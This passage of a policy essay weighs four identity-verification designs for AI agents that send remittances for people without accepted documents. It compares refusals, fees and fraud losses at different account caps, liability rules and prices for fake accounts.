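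Software can check an agent's limits before every payment, whereas banks in the de-risking studies relied heavily on checking customers when they signed up and looking for suspicious patterns afterwards. Agents may therefore need less identity checking than bank accounts for small purchases, although they can do damage faster when nobody enforces a limit.

The legal protections that help people get bank accounts carry over least to AI agents. The EU gives legal residents a right to a basic bank account, and Nigeria's central bank could inspect branches to check whether they offered simple accounts. Websites, AI companies and networks such as Cloudflare mostly have no comparable duty to serve a person's agent. Discrimination and disability law may limit whom they refuse, but a general right to use a shop doesn't necessarily include a right to send software there.

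Without such a duty, people depend on competitors being willing to serve them. In the American counties where small banks shrank, larger banks took over much of the business. Someone whose document the software can't read may get less help from a rival AI company. Anthropic uses Persona for its checks and the complaints on OpenAI's forum concern the same firm, so she could fail at both companies for the same reason. Public offices have a stronger obligation, since a benefits agency that turns away a claimant's agent still has to deal with her claim. But it could do so by sending her a paper form, which may be what she needed the agent to fill in.

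## Four designs tested on one case

Suppose 1,000 people each want an AI agent to send $200 a month to relatives abroad through a money-transfer firm. Of these, 899 are honest and have documents the firm accepts. Another 100, like Josefina, are honest but lack those documents. The last is a fraudster who sends $200 of someone else's money abroad from each account he can get, and nobody can recover it. The firm could handle these people in four ways.

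- Under full identification, the firm asks everyone for a photo ID and a selfie, and keeps their names.
- Under hidden identity, a separate issuer runs the same check, and the firm learns only that a verified person stands behind the agent. An authority can order the issuer to reveal the name.
- Under capped accounts, the firm identifies the operator and holds it liable, but asks users only for a working phone number.
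- Under tiers, people with accepted documents take the photo check, and staff review the failures. People without those documents can offer other evidence, such as a consular card, an expired passport or a reference. The law obliges the firm to offer them its lowest tier.

### What the case assumes

The $2,400 a year in this case is slightly low. According to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026), a UN official put the typical transfer at $300 to $400, sent nine or ten times a year, which comes to at least $2,700.

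The firm's earnings are based on those of Remitly, a digital transfer company. FXC Intelligence (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Remitly earned $495 million in revenue on $24 billion sent, or about $4.10 per $200. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out interest, tax and some other costs, was $115 million, or 96 cents per $200. Remitly's (2026) figures for the last quarter of 2025 give 85 cents. The firm in this case therefore earns $1 per transfer, or $12 a year per customer, before it pays for identity checks and fraud. This slightly understates the firm's earnings, because Remitly's profit is calculated after subtracting the cost of its own checks and fraud losses.

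Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists a price of $1.50 for checking an ID document against a selfie and 50 cents for a check that works only for US Social Security numbers. The software rejects 10.5 percent of genuine people, the same rate as the best product in the US government's test. A staff review takes ten minutes and costs $6.67.

Customers the firm refuses send cash instead. Worldwide, digital transfers cost about 4 percent on average and cash transfers about 7 percent, according to the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*, so a refused customer who sends $200 a month pays $14 instead of $8, or $72 more a year. The gap on a particular route may be smaller or larger. In the United States, the Dallas Fed puts the cost of sending $200 through cash-based firms at 4 to 10 percent. A 1 percent federal tax that began in 2026 and falls mainly on cash could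 add $2 a month, but the case leaves it out.

The remaining assumptions are invented:

- The fraudster has $100 to spend on accounts. He must get them all before his first theft, because the firm then looks for similar accounts and closes them. He can run at most 20 without standing out.
- A borrowed verified identity costs him $50, and a convincing false piece of alternative evidence costs $10.
- Of the 100 people without accepted documents, 90 can supply other evidence. Staff approve nine in ten of the honest people who fail the selfie check, and the rest drop to the lowest tier.
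- Every account has a cap of $200 a month, so that only the identity rules differ.
- The firm repays victims in full, except under capped accounts, where the operator does. The profit comparison pools the money of the two companies.

Under capped accounts, the fraudster needs only phone numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that a fake phone verification in the United States cost an average of 26 cents over the year to July 2025. At that price, 20 would cost him about $5.20.

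### Results at a $200 cap

| Over one year | Full identification | Hidden identity | Capped accounts | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest people refused | 194 | 194 | 0 | 10 |
| Extra fees they pay | $13,970 | $13,970 | $0 | $720 |
| Largest loss from the fraudster | $400 | $400 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of checks | $1,350 | $1,350 | Close to $0 | $2,710 |
| Total of the three costs | $15,720 | $15,720 | $4,000 | $5,430 |
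| Whom a victim can reach | The firm, and the person who lent an identity | The firm, and the lender if an authority orders a trace | The operator | The firm, and anyone who gave a false reference |
| Do the companies gain by refusing people without accepted documents? | Yes, about $1,250 | Yes, about $1,250 | No, they lose about $80 | Yes, about $1,140 |

Full identification turns away the 100 people without accepted documents and another 94 who have documents but fail the selfie check. Some of the 94 would pass on a second attempt, since Stripe says poor photographs are the most common reason legitimate users are rejected. Full identification prevents $3,600 more fraud than capped accounts but costs honest people nearly $14,000 more in fees.

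That comparison depends on how much refused customers lose. If everyone the firm refused could switch to another app at the same price, full identification would have the lowest total, at about $1,750. Capped accounts have the lower total once a refused customer loses more than about $1 a month. The estimate of $6 is well above that, and it counts only fees, not the trip to a shop or the lost help of an agent that can explain things in Spanish.

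Hidden identity gives the same figures, because the issuer uses the same software, which makes the same mistakes. It helps people who would avoid the service if the firm recorded their names. If one in 20 of the people with accepted documents felt that way, 45 people would stay away under full identification, and some of them might trust an issuer. That trust may be hard to win in the United States, where the Treasury expanded bank data-sharing rules in June 2026 as part of the immigration crackdown (ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026)). A migrant would want to know whether those rules could apply to the issuer.

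Capped accounts exclude none of the 999 honest people but expose victims to the most fraud. The companies keep $7,990 a year after fraud, compared with $7,910 under full identification, because a firm that checks everyone also loses good customers. The operator has to be identified instead, and its owners can have the same trouble with documents. The Treasury's November proposal on the owners of business accounts, which WilmerHale describes, could stop a community group founded by people like Josefina from running its own agent service.

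Tiers cut the number of people refused to ten and halve the fraud, but they cost the most to run. The lowest tier earns the firm $1,190 a year. It takes $730 of staff time and adds $1,600 of fraud, so a firm free to choose would close it. The firm would not have to review the same honest customers again in later years, but the tier would still lose about $480 a year.

Under all four designs, an account costs the fraudster less than the $200 he can take with it, so a profit-seeking fraudster would go ahead. A cap below $50 would make borrowed identities unprofitable but would also make the service useless for sending $200.

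### Services that already allow small transfers without documents

Some American transfer services already offer something close to capped accounts. Xoom, which belongs to PayPal, lets customers in the United States send up to $2,999 in 24 hours and $9,999 in 180 days with only the information in their profiles. Someone who sends $200 a month uses $1,200 of the 180-day limit. Above that limit, Xoom asks for a Social Security number or an identity document. In Australia, its customers can't send any money until they have shown a document.

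American law leaves room for this, although other rules on money laundering still apply. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), firms other than banks must keep records of individual transfers of $3,000 or more. The plan that the Treasury withdrew in November would have lowered that threshold to $250 for cross-border transfers. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that some commenters had warned it would interfere with remittances and push people towards services with less oversight.

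If Josefina's agent had tried a transfer app instead of the bank, she would probably still have faced the bank's identity check, because such apps usually take the money from a card or a bank account.

### Raising the cap

With everything else unchanged, the total cost of each design rises with the cap, because the fraudster can take more from each account.

| Monthly cap on each account | Full identification or hidden identity | Capped accounts | Tiers |
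|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $15,720 | $4,000 | $5,430 |
| $400 | $16,120 | $8,000 | $7,430 |
| $1,000 | $17,320 | $20,000 | $13,430 |
| $2,000 | $19,320 | $40,000 | $23,430 |

Capped accounts cost least up to a cap of about $340. Tiers cost least from there to about $1,490, and the two designs that verify everyone cost least above that. At a cap of $400, which would cover the typical transfer that Global Issues reports, tiers therefore cost least by a small margin. Even at $200, tiers would be the better choice for someone who thinks a dollar stolen from a victim is at least 1.7 times as bad as an extra dollar in fees for a refused customer.

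In practice, firms usually give verified customers higher limits. If verified customers could send $10,000 a day, as Xoom's can, the fraudster could use two borrowed identities to send $20,000, five times the $4,000 he could take from 20 accounts capped at $200. Verifying customers reduces the largest possible loss only if the limit for a verified customer stays below $2,000. A firm could start every customer on the low cap, whatever identity documents she has, and raise it when she needs to send more.

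### Changing who pays

As fraud losses rise, demanding a photo ID from everyone becomes profitable for companies before it lowers the total cost. Companies would earn more by switching from capped accounts once each fraudulent account costs them more than about $204, so a $10 processing charge on top of the stolen $200 would be enough. With a $300 cap, capped accounts would still have the lowest total cost, but no company acting for profit would choose them.

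Liability matters even more for tiers. A firm that has to repay the full $200 gains by closing the lowest tier. If the law limited its liability to $86 for each bad account, it would break even on that tier, and with a lower limit it would profit from keeping the tier open. The tier would also just break even under full liability if the firm made $2 per transfer instead of $1.

That figure is uncertain for small senders. Remitly had just over 10 million active customers in the quarter when they sent $24 billion, so the average customer sent nearly $800 a month. Someone who sends $200 may earn the firm less per dollar than the average customer if each transfer has a fixed cost, or more if small transfers carry higher percentage fees.

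### Changing the price of an account

The 20-account limit protects the capped design from very cheap phone numbers. Without it, the fraudster could spend his whole $100, and the number of accounts he got would depend on the country. These are the Cambridge researchers' average prices for a fake phone verification.

| Country | Price of one verification | Accounts for $100 | Largest loss under capped accounts |
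|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 20 | $4,000 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 30 | $6,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | 384 | $76,800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 1,000 | $200,000 |

At Japanese prices, capped accounts would still have the lowest total. At Australian prices they would cost slightly more than tiers, and at American or British prices they would have by far the highest total of the four. Tiers become cheaper than capped accounts when the price of an account falls below about $3.60. Below about $1.27, even full identification costs less than capped accounts.

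These prices are for websites and apps in general, and a transfer service is probably harder to fool. Bought verifications also don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and more than 90 percent with another. Still, a firm that can't spot linked accounts should not rely on phone numbers. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. So where capped accounts look safest, a SIM seller may already have checked the customer's ID, and people without ID may struggle to get a phone number.

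Verified accounts are for sale too. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a site selling TikTok accounts that appear to have passed China's real-name check. If a verified identity cost $10 instead of $50, the fraudster could take $2,000 under full identification instead of $400. Under tiers, if the price of false evidence rose from $10 to more than $25, he could afford at most three accounts, and tiers would do better than capped accounts even at a $200 cap. If that price fell below about $1.70 and he could run any number of accounts, tiers would do worse than full identification.

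### What tiers need

The calculation already assumes that firms must offer the lowest tier. For this duty to work, firms would also need limits on their liability when they follow the rules, and they would have to publish their refusal rates and let applicants appeal.

Limiting a firm's liability removes most of its reason to avoid the group. A firm that asked for the listed evidence, kept to the cap and watched for linked accounts might pay $80 of each $200 loss. It would then be about $60 a year better off offering the lowest tier. A fund could pay victims the other $120, which in this case would take $1,200 a year, or about 10 cents per transfer. Firms should pay into the fund whether or not they serve the group, so that none saves money by refusing.

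Current American policy pushes the other way. In June 2026 the Treasury warned banks about "red flags" tied to undocumented customers (Banker & Tradesman, *Treasury Warns Banks of 'Red Flags' Tied to Undocumented Customers*, 2026). *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that it is unclear what regulators now expect, especially of smaller banks. A limit that applies only to firms that have followed the rules gives little comfort to a firm that can't tell whether it has followed them.

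The main danger of limited liability is that a firm that doesn't pay for fraud stops looking for it. Suppose the firm in this case let everyone into the lowest tier without a staff review, and this halved the price of false evidence. The firm would save $730 in staff time, and the fraudster could open 20 accounts instead of ten. If the firm paid less than about $73 for each bad account, it would be better off dropping the reviews, and if it paid more than about $86, it would be better off dropping the tier. No regulator could set a limit that precisely for every firm, which is a strong objection to relying on the limit alone. A regulator could instead make the reviews a condition of the protection and inspect firms for compliance, but the cost of inspection would add to the totals above.

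Published refusal rates would show whether a firm was meeting its duty, but a single percentage would be of little use because it mixes honest people with fraudsters. A more useful report would give how many people started an application, how many failed at each step, which documents they offered, and how many of those who failed were later approved by staff. In this case, the figures would show that staff approved 85 of the 94 people who failed the selfie check, which is good evidence that the software was mostly refusing honest people.

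A firm can improve these figures without treating anyone better. If a firm using full identification announced at the start that applicants needed a passport, the 100 people without accepted documents might never apply. Its published refusal rate for honest applicants would then fall from 19 to 10.5 percent, even though it served the same customers. Regulators could deal with the missing applicants by sending test customers, much as Findley and colleagues tested firms that sell companies. A few people with consular cards could apply at each firm every year, and would be harder to discourage than ordinary applicants. Detailed figures might also help fraudsters find the most lenient firm, so firms could give the regulator the full breakdown and publish only the broad categories.

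An appeal would let a refused applicant take her case to someone who can overrule the software, and would require the firm to tell her which step she failed. Some firms now offer less. Ria, another money-transfer company, lets people try again seven days after a failed check and says that in the meantime they may be able to send a smaller amount or send in person. Waiting a week doesn't help someone whose document the software can't read, though sending in person might.

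Fraudsters can appeal too, and an AI agent lets them do it for almost nothing. A thousand appeals at ten minutes each would take 167 hours and cost the firm about $6,670, almost as much as the $7,160 that tiers leave it in a year. The firm would then have a strong reason to reject appeals without reading them. It could require a live video call or a visit to a shop, which an agent can't easily do a thousand times, though convincing fake video will make the calls less effective. Both requirements are harder to meet for people who work long hours or live far from a shop, so the firm should let an applicant keep the low cap while she waits if she has offered any acceptable evidence. An appeal would not help the ten people who have no evidence of any kind, and they would still pay $14 to send cash.
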